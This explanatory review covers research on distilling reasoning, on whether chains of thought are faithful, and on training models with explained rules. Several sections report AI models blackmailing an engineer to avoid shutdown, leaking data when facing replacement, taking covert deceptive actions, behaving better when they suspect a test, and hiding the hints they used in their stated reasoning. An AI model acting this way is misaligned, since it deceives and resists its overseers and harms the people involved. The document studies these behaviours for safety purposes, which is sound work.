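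Such luck is more common with only 23 possible values than in ordinary arithmetic, so the 31.6% isn't a good estimate for other tasks. Valid traces were still much more likely to come with a correct answer. At 23 operations, 94% of them did, compared with 32% of invalid traces.

The researchers also tested how the student chooses its steps. In training, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain, so a student could leave out irrelevant facts by calculating toward that quantity. When the researchers asked about other quantities in the same problems, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% for problems built with 20 operations, and most of the extra steps led toward the original target. The student had partly learned a shortcut, but it still adapted to the new question in most cases.

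### Better medical answers with worse explanations

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that a student's answers can improve while its reasoning steps get worse. They trained Qwen3 8B on about 20,000 traces that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had written for medical exam questions. A judge model, told to ignore tone and fluency, then checked each of the student's steps for factual errors. Two clinicians also labeled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them.

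| Measure | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Steps with an error, judge model | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with an error, first clinician | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Steps with an error, second clinician | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

The judge was harsher than the clinicians, so the true error rate is uncertain, but all three found a clear increase. In one case the student chose the right option but confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

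The two trends are compatible because an exam answer is a choice among a few options. The vote over 64 answers corrected the answers to 159 questions. In 123 of them the correct option had already been the runner-up, so a modest shift in probability was enough to put it first. A trace makes many medical claims, and the final choice doesn't test most of them. This result fits the account by Yu, Liang and colleagues, because a student that learns mainly how to lay out an expert's argument may fill the gaps in its knowledge with false claims.

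The increase in faulty steps didn't show up in accuracy or calibration. The student's confidence matched its accuracy better after training. Developers often discard traces with wrong answers before reusing the rest as training data, but that wouldn't have removed the problem. On the 784 questions where the sampled answer was right both before and after training, the share of faulty steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

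Some of the increase came from traces that the teacher wrote after seeing the correct option, which made up 4.3% of the total. Without them, the average increase in faulty steps per question fell from 16.0 to 11.8 percentage points on a 500-question subset. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect in mathematics, where showing the answer to the model that wrote the traces lowered test accuracy by 16.2 points. A filter that checks only final answers can't detect this problem. Better training can also improve students' traces without changing their answers. With the method in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), students wrote shorter traces with fewer repetitions, even on problems that all the compared students solved.

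Errors in the traces don't always increase this much, and sometimes they decrease. Jiang and colleagues saw a smaller increase with the larger Qwen3 32B, from 22.8% to 30.6%. On school science questions, the error rate fell slightly. It also fell for Mistral 7B on the medical questions, from 56.5% to 49.1%, but that model started with much lower accuracy and had more to learn from the teacher. The researchers suggest the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves many claims unchecked and the student can already imitate an expert's style without having the expert's knowledge.

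## Can a model's stated reasons be trusted as evidence?

If the refund shop asks its student what it learned, the student's explanation may include reasons it doesn't use or leave out ones it does. Researchers therefore test explanations by changing something that should affect the answer if the explanation is faithful, then checking whether the answer changes.

### Planting a cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. Anthropic researchers repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models could also learn to exploit hints through reinforcement learning,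 and they then acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews this work and extends it to 12 open models.

Suppose a model answers B to a biology question. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model now answers C. The added sentence very probably caused the change. If the trace credits the professor, it is faithful in that respect. If it only gives biological arguments for C, it has left out the deciding factor. The score is

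acknowledgment rate = changed answers whose trace credits the hint / all answers that changed to the hinted option

Young collected 10,276 changed answers and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and it also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claims | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
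| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second method searched for telltale phrases first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. It put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%, but it counted any mention of the professor, while Claude counted only traces that showed signs of relying on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

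A model that was unsure of its answer might switch for reasons other than the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then planting a wrong answer it is unlikely to reach by chance.

A cue can also appear in a trace without a stated decision to follow it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often traces included a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views. The 15 models tested received questions on contested subjects, such as a local vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of those views. Traces from all 15 included such a decision less often when the signs came from a software tool than when the same text appeared in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Each question had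 only two sides, so some answers probably matched the user's view by coincidence, with no decision to report.

A cue test covers only the factor that the researcher planted. A trace that credits the professor could still be wrong about everything else.

### Cutting and altering the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's written reasoning instead of the question. In one of their problems, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option.

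In the truncation test, the researchers cut the trace short, for example after the sentence about the 30%, and ask for an answer immediately. If the model still chooses 7.2%, it didn't need to write out the multiplication. In the alteration test, they changed the 24% in the trace to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The answer followed the altered step, even though the question still gave 24%.

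On algebra problems like this one, the model's answer after the full trace differed from its immediate answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. The model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions without any steps, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

A model that gives the same answer after researchers corrupt its reasoning may have noticed the error and corrected it, rather than ignored the steps. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models still reached right answers from corrupted reasoning after the researchers had removed the question, so they can't simply have solved the problem from scratch.

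The effect of changing a trace also depends on where the change is made. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) estimates the point in a trace where a model settles on its answer. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when 20% of the text before that point was corrupted, and in 95% when 20% of the text after it was corrupted. The later text often included passages where the model seemed to recheck its work, but these had little or no influence on the answer.

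A changed answer can also be misleading evidence that a model relies on the stated reasoning, because the model may just be copying the last line. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the final third of worked solutions to grade-school problems and gave them to Qwen2.5 3B. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", but by only 4 points when Garcia first deleted that line. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, several 7-billion-parameter models got almost nothing right, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

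Even a well-controlled test of this kind measures whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text describes the computation. Lanham and colleagues point out that a model could reach an answer first and then accurately describe how it got there. Removing that description would not change the answer, even though the description was faithful.

### Changing a step inside the network

After a text edit, the model can reason from the altered word even if it would not have used the step it originally wrote. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text editing with activation patching on the same problems. The problems were chains of two to six lookups among invented names, so the model couldn't know the answers beforehand.

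In a smaller example of the same kind, the prompt says that Blim's friend is Dorv, Dorv's boss is Tace and Kell's boss is Sund, and asks for the boss of Blim's friend. The model writes "Step 1: Dorv" and answers Tace. In a second run, the prompt says that Blim's friend is Kell instead, and the model writes "Step 1: Kell". The researchers copy the activations at "Kell" into the first run, replacing those at "Dorv". The text still reads "Dorv", but if the model uses what it has stored at that step, its answer should change to Sund. Any other new answer would show only that the copying had disrupted something.

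With Qwen3 4B, patching produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% for patches at random positions. Editing the text produced it 88.2% of the time. On steps that went through both tests, the gap was 11.4 percentage points, with 111 steps passing only the text test and 14 passing only the patching test. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, which had two lookups, at 20.2 points. It was 6.6 points on problems with six lookups.

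Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the written steps matter. They are probably right, but some of the gap between the text-editing and patching results may come from the patching itself. When they patched the original fact in the prompt, which the model has to use, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time, less often than after a text edit. A failed patch therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the step.

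The results for the smaller Qwen3 1.7B are more worrying. Its patching score fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on problems with six, even though the researchers included only runs that ended in the right answer. On the longer problems, it often wrote orderly steps and a correct answer, but there was little sign that the answer depended on those steps.

### Comparing a trace with a circuit

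Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to judge individual reasoning traces by mapping the computation behind them as circuits. A circuit shows which internal components contribute to an output and how they connect. Building one for every word would take too much memory, so their system builds them only for a few important words in each sentence.

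It then builds two graphs with one point per sentence. One comes from the circuits, and the other from the model's activations as it processes the written sentences. The system scores a trace by how much the two graphs differ, both in the content of each sentence and in the links between sentences. It learns from traces that people have labeled faithful or unfaithful. The table shows how often each method agreed with those labels on traces from Llama 3.1 8B:

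| Method | Logic | Factual questions | Algebra | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncating the trace | 35.2% | 40.0% | 72.4% | 46.4% |
| Adding mistakes | 57.5% | 51.1% | 71.6% | 46.4% |
| Judge model reading the trace | 52.9% | 61.1% | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| Comparing trace and circuit | 69.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

The circuit comparison did best on all four sets, but the labels are a weak standard. The labelers looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that don't lead to the answer, and couldn't see the model's computation. The system had also trained on such labels, which gives it an advantage over truncation and added mistakes. Detectors transferred poorly between algebra and other subjects in both directions.

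### Correct steps that the answer doesn't use

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had models multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. For 47 × 36, these are 282 and 1,410, which add up to 1,692. To test whether a model adds them, the researchers changed one slightly, say from 282 to 285. A model that adds will then write 1,695, while one that has recalled the answer will still write 1,692.

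They used the results to train probes that classify new problems from the model's activations. By this measure, on 23.6% of problems Qwen3 8B wrote consistent long multiplication but didn't use it to get its result. Llama 3.1 8B more often did the reverse. On 26.2% of problems, its result depended on the partial products, but the total it wrote wasn't their sum. The probes were right 83% to 91% of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

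A fluent and correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the reasoning it gives. A model can learn to write an explanation without using it to decide, like a refund student that mentions the supplier but only counts days.

An unfaithful explanation is equally weak evidence that the model learned no reasoning. Training with a loss that scores only answers can teach a model to use a reason without teaching it to report that reason. When Claude said it had carried the 1, it misdescribed its method, but the method worked. Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

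### Training models to explain themselves

Hong and colleagues also rewarded models for giving correct answers and for writing traces that agreed with the probe. Agreement improved on most tasks. In multiplication, it improved because the models began to use their written steps. Among problems where agreement had improved, changing a partial product changed the output 29% of the time before training and 72% after. The corresponding shares hardly moved on questions that combine two facts and on questions with planted hints, where the models had mostly changed what they reported. The changes across all test problems were smaller.

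*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested whether training a model to explain itself faithfully in one style carries over to other styles. The models labeled short texts, for example calling "I hate waking up early" negative. A model could explain its label by naming the most important word ("hate"), blanking that word out, or changing the sentence so that the label flips ("I love waking up early"). The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if the edit it implied changed the model's label.

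To create training examples, they blanked out each word in turn and measured its influence:

influence of a word = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the word)

They then trained the model to give explanations based on its most influential word. These are the shares of faithful explanations for a 13-billion-parameter model on social media posts:

| Style of explanation | Before training | After training |
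|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank out the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change the sentence | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on correct labels alone produced no such gain. A model trained only to name words also improved at the other two styles, so it had learned more than a format. Only naming words transferred reliably to other tasks, and that transfer was small, at 4 to 7 points.

Most explanations in the first two styles still failed after training, but the test is harsh. If a post contains two angry words, removing either one may leave the label unchanged, even though both mattered.

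### Explanations that follow a change in behavior

Explanation data can also go out of date. Developers usually record how a model behaves, write explanations to match, and train the model on them. But that training changes the model's behavior, so the explanations it learns to give may describe how it behaved before the training rather than how it behaves now.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that this doesn't have to happen. The researchers gave Qwen3 8B exam questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change without the hint. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training explanation is then that the answer would change to B. If the model later answers B in both cases, that explanation is out of date, and the correct one is that the answer would stay the same.

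The researchers never updated the explanations, but they added a term to the loss that kept the model's answers close to its original ones:

loss = explanation loss + λ × KL( original answers ‖ current answers )

Some answers changed anyway. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fit its new behavior 79% of the time. It was 82% for moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the extra term, behavior changed much more, and the explanations matched the old behavior better than the new.

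The researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the changed model, to test whether the new behavior was just easier to predict. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, while the changed model was right about itself 88% of the time. Before any explanation training, Qwen was right only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples in its prompt.

The explanations also extended to behavior that the explanation data did not cover. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain only its answers to real ones. In 90.5% of cases, the model correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers to the nonsense questions.

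Patching suggests that the model uses some of the same computation to produce its answer and its explanation. When the researchers copied activations between prompts, the changes that affected the answer most also tended to affect the explanation most. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the extra term.

This seems to work only while most of the explanations still fit the model's current behavior. When the researchers controlled the share of explanations that fit, it worked at 70% and failed at 60%. They also report learning-rate experiments that don't match this account, so other conditions probably matter. Each model learned to explain the effect of only one kind of cue, always in the same wording.

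These explanations identify which inputs matter, but not how the model gets from them to an answer. That could be enough for the refund shop. For example, a student's explanation might be that it would still approve a 20-day-old order if the claim were closed, which would mean the claim entry doesn't decide that case. The shop could check this by changing the entry and asking for a new decision, which is essentially how Guo and colleagues produced their training explanations.

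## Does teaching the reasons for good conduct improve behavior in new situations?

Developers can't write a training example for every situation a model will meet, so they need good conduct to carry over from the examples they have. One proposal is to teach the model why a rule exists as well as what it requires. The refund shop could tell its student that the 30-day limit depends on the supplier, and hope the student then approves the order from day 45 with an open claim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tried versions of this approach in safety training.

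### A safety policy that disappears before training

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its first reasoning models to follow its safety policies. The developers start with a model that has been trained to be helpful but not on any safety data. They give it a request and the relevant policy, and it writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which is also given the policy, filters out poor responses. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the first model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the second model is again given the policy and scores new answers.

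This is a form of context distillation, but much of the deleted policy remains in the traces, where it is quoted and applied to the case. The student therefore trains on the policy's content as well as its effects. Earlier methods used written principles only to label or score answers, so the model had to infer the principles from examples. In one case from OpenAI, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police can't trace. The trained model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

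### Fewer covert actions and more talk of tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, applied the method to scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. They wrote a short specification that forbids strategic deception and covert actions. A covert action is deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The specification also requires the model to refuse and report when it can't comply, and rules out excuses such as the greater good.

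OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that after this training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. The 26 evaluations covered more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built them separately from the training tasks, so the models can't have passed by repeating familiar answers. Deception fell less in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, from 31.4% to 14.2%, although OpenAI measured it differently.

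OpenAI said it wanted a model that avoids scheming "for the right reasons". A model could earn a perfect score by behaving well whenever it expects scrutiny, just as someone punished for cheating may only learn to avoid getting caught. OpenAI hoped to prevent this by training models to reason from a written specification of principles, and the trained models did quote the principles in new environments. But apart from linking deception to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, the specification mostly states rules and gives few reasons for them. A model can also write reasoning that its answer doesn't use, as Hong and colleagues found with long multiplication.

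The training also made the models remark more often that they might be in a test, which makes the result harder to interpret. For o3, the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Covert actions increased when the researchers deleted such remarks from the chain of thought and decreased when they inserted them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks the situation is real. But the remarks were still rare, so awareness of being tested could account for the whole drop in covert actions only if the models often recognized a test without writing it down.

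Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training with rewards can't solve this problem. They describe an email agent that negotiates a deal and must never disclose private messages. One possible agent never discloses them, and another does so only when nobody will notice and it would close the deal. The two behave the same way and earn the same reward when a violation would be noticed, but the second earns more when a violation would go unnoticed and is the only way to close the deal. They say that showing the model the rule doesn't help, because training scores only its behavior.

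This is the same as the refund problem, with "will anyone notice?" in place of the claim entry. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the argument establishes only what rewards can't distinguish, not what a given model has learned. They also concede that part of it doesn't apply to fine-tuning on documents that explain norms, because such documents attach no penalty to a violation. They add that these documents still contain nothing about unnoticed conduct. That seems too strong, since a story can describe an AI that keeps a secret when nobody is watching, though the story wouldn't be evidence that the model does the same.

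### Refusals with and without good reasoning

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers now mainly blame a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to fill this gap in Claude Sonnet 4, using the average of the model's rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

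They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI turned down the unethical option. This helped surprisingly little. They then added an instruction when the model wrote its responses and removed it before training. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only responses that turned down the unethical option, but these responses discussed the model's ethical obligations more often.

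Their most efficient data was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defenses should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

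| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, plain refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, written under the added instruction | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

In the final rewrite, Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and improves the response. Skipping this step removed nearly all of the benefit. Without an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate rose only to 2%, within the margin of error.

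The advice data can't have taught a narrow habit such as "don't blackmail the engineer", because the AI in that data never faces a threat or has to choose an action itself. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

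It is less certain that the reasons made the difference. The drop from 15% to about 3% is good evidence that something besides the refusal matters, and Kutasov and colleagues got similar results with 8,000 transcripts in each set. But an instruction to be open and defer to humans can change what the model does as well as how it explains itself. For example, the model may report a problem to its managers instead of just ignoring the chance to cheat. Similarly, the final rewrite improves the advice and tone as well as the explanation.

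A stricter test would keep the conduct the same and replace the explanations with irrelevant or scrambled ones. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with commonsense questions, and scrambled explanations placed after the answer helped almost as much as intelligible ones. Kutasov and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The "reasoning" in their work was the explanation shown to the user, because they had turned off the model's private thinking.

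### Reciting principles and acting on them

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching models the constitution through documents, including blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large collection that emphasized stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form.

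A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check, the researchers compared models trained on different sets of documents. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalized the content. But the sets differed in size, and training on more documents could have improved recall and conduct separately, so the correlation is weak evidence that the knowledge guided the behavior.

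But the researchers also found that, after this training, the model's answers about what Claude believes differed from its answers about what it believes itself. They take this as a sign that the model hadn't fully taken on the character the documents describe. The difference remained when they added high-quality conversations to the training, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* similarly reports that early finetuned versions of Gemini 3 Flash could list the traits described in the documents but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After the researchers improved the documents and added example conversations, the model did better on most tests that differed from its training, such as a long conversation with a user who has delusions. The documents were hard to write well, and the team spent weeks on versions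 that damaged the model's other abilities.

### One set of examples, two values

Most of these experiments changed the reasons and the examples together. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) kept the examples fixed. During midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on documents about its specification, the text that sets out how it should behave.

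One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a belief in affordable goods, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American things. Both were then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese data, like the refund data, fit more than one rule, and the documents influenced which one the model learned.

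The documents might have had this effect on their own, however, since reading praise of affordable goods could make a model favor them without any cheese conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two effects. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, they calculated

interaction = (T with both − T with examples only) − (T with documents only − T with neither)

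Suppose the documents raise the value by 10 points without the cheese examples and by 30 points with them. The 20-point difference is the interaction, and only this difference is evidence that the documents change what the model learns from the examples. Across six models with two values each, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, it was 16 points for the American value and about −4, indistinguishable from zero, for affordability. The reproduction was approximate, with one training run per condition instead of the original four. The results suggest that the effect is real but small and unreliable in models of this size.

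Li and colleagues also tested the method on more serious behavior. Two larger models acted as a company's email agent, discovered they might be replaced, and had a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. The models had been fine-tuned on short conversations without tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning (deliberative baseline) | 48% | 14% |
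| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the released models and measured about 3% and 11% for the last row, so the large improvement replicated. The deliberative baseline copies only the fine-tuning stage of OpenAI's method, without the reinforcement learning that follows. Facing replacement was a new situation for the models, but the topic was familiar because the specification had explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and had drawn on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. In the discussion under the online version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, the researchers add that the Qwen models, unlike those in the cheese experiment, had already learned to be chat assistants before training on the documents.

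The advantage of the documents shrank when examples were plentiful. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result. But with the most data, Qwen3 trained only on examples with written reasoning did about as well as Qwen3 also trained on the documents. Both took almost no misaligned actions, so the test was too easy to separate them. It therefore remains open whether explanatory documents teach something that examples can't, or just teach the same thing with fewer examples.

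### Explained rules against more rules

Anthropic's constitution favors judgment over fixed rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the constitution's argument that rules are predictable but can't cover every situation, while judgment can adapt to new ones. One could also argue that values are too vague to restrain a model and that more detailed rules would cover more cases.

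Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with three specifications built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the reasons behind them, and a third divided them into many subrules until it was as long as the explained version. The amount of training text was the same for all three. Both longer specifications reduced misaligned actions. The researchers also looked for "policy misuse" in the models' reasoning, which means reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action:

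| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Learning the reasons gave the models less material for excuses, although a rule with a purpose might be expected to invite exceptions. In the refund case, a student that knew only the 30-day limit might decide that it exists to protect the shop's reputation and waive it for an angry customer. Knowing that the limit comes from the supplier's deadline leaves less room for that interpretation. This comparison is the best-controlled evidence for explaining rules, because neither length nor quantity of text can account for the difference. But it covers one area of conduct and two related models, and on Qwen3 the gap between reasons and subrules was only two points.

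A model may also learn to apply whatever principles it is given. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models draft an answer, criticize it against the principles in the prompt and revise it. The principles changed from one training prompt to the next, so memorizing a fixed set wouldn't have been enough. When the principles were unfamiliar, a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to those of ordinary models given the same principles in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The trained models also did better with principles from medicine and finance. These results measure skill at reasoning from supplied principles. Because the principles stay in the prompt during use, the experiment doesn't test whether a model retains them after they are removed.

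### What a few contrary examples can undo

Real training data are rarely consistent, and a few examples can favor the wrong motive. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both motives led to the same choice. On new assignments where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

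The researchers then changed 164 of the assignments, or 2%, so that the right answer was the cheapest crew instead of the one selected under the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before. Asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change.

The result is less surprising given that every assignment that could distinguish the two motives favored profit. The other 98% fit both motives, so they gave the model no reason to prefer either one. But the midtrained motives also weakened when 10% of the assignments favored each motive, so the evidence didn't have to be unanimous to weaken them.

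The same thing happened to a lesser degree in their reproduction of the Qwen experiments. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. The documents therefore offered some protection, but it was gone when 20% of the examples were contrary, with the rate at 67%, close to the model's original rate.

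Rules that appeared only in the documents had a weak effect on behavior. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the other two raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following them from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these clauses without working through a case. The charter is largely a procedure, with instructions such as giving the run to the crew that has had the fewest this year, so the experiment tests whether models apply rules they have read about more than whether they can derive conduct from a reason.

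### Rival explanations for the gains

Better data alone could explain some of these results. Stronger responses differ from weaker ones in many ways, and models pick up patterns that nobody intended. Google DeepMind researchers wrote sensible examples of a model asking for clarification when requests were vague. The trained model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" It had learned how often questions appeared in the examples without learning the reason for asking them.

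More varied training data can also help, even without explanations. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to their reinforcement learning tasks. The tools were never useful, but the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations, without first training on explanatory documents. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training only on conversations about health also reduced deception and cheating in other areas. Broad improvement therefore doesn't require documents about reasons. However, the model was also rewarded for explaining its thinking, so its responses may have included reasons.

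A third possibility is that the training changes which character the model plays. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct depended partly on the name. Stories about admirable AIs may lead the model to expect better behavior from AIs in general, and this could change how it acts in new situations without any reasoning about a particular rule. But the stories also explain the characters' reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which element matters.

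OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports the result that fits least well with the idea that teaching reasons improves behavior. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that made good choices, and another on the same number about AIs that made bad ones. Both sets explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. After training in mathematics and coding, the two models scored about the same on most chat tests, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On one broad test of concern for human welfare, the model trained on documents about bad choices did better than the one trained on documents about good choices.

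OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the whole subject more prominent to the model, whichever choice they defended. But these models had no safety training afterward, and Li and colleagues had found that documents and examples work much better together than alone.

Awareness of being tested could contribute to any of these gains. Training on documents and conversations full of ethical dilemmas might teach a model to recognize an artificial dilemma and behave well in it. A model can detect that a situation looks staged without having been trained on descriptions of the particular test. This could have happened with Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's blackmail test, even though its pre-training ended before Anthropic published the test. OpenAI says its midtraining experiments didn't control for awareness of being tested.

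These studies measured only behavior, which here includes what a model writes in its reasoning and says about its values. The researchers edited prompts, training data and chains of thought, but they didn't trace whether a reason inside the network led to the decision. A model that declines to blackmail someone because of the harm it would do would get the same score as one that declines whenever a story seems to be leading toward blackmail.

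## How could interpretability tell reasons from outputs?

To find out whether a reason led to a decision, researchers have to examine the activations that come before the answer and change some of them. They could combine probing and activation patching into a six-step test:

1. Name an intermediate quantity that the reason needs and the shortcut doesn't.
2. Build cases where the reason and the shortcut give different answers.
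3. Train a probe to read the quantity from the student's activations.
4. Swap the quantity's internal value between two runs and see whether the answer changes as the reason predicts.
5. Repeat the measurements on the original model, with and without the scaffold, and on a student trained on the same answers written without it.
6. Copy activations from the original model with its scaffold into the student without it.

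### Choosing the quantity and the cases

In the refund student, the shop would look for an internal value that represents whether the supplier will pay. A closed claim and a note about a bankruptcy should both change that value in the same way. This is a better quantity than whether the claim on the supplier is open. A student that only counts days doesn't need to track the claim, but an open claim is only a sign that the supplier will pay. If the supplier went bankrupt with some claims still open, a student that looked for the word "open" would go on approving refunds.

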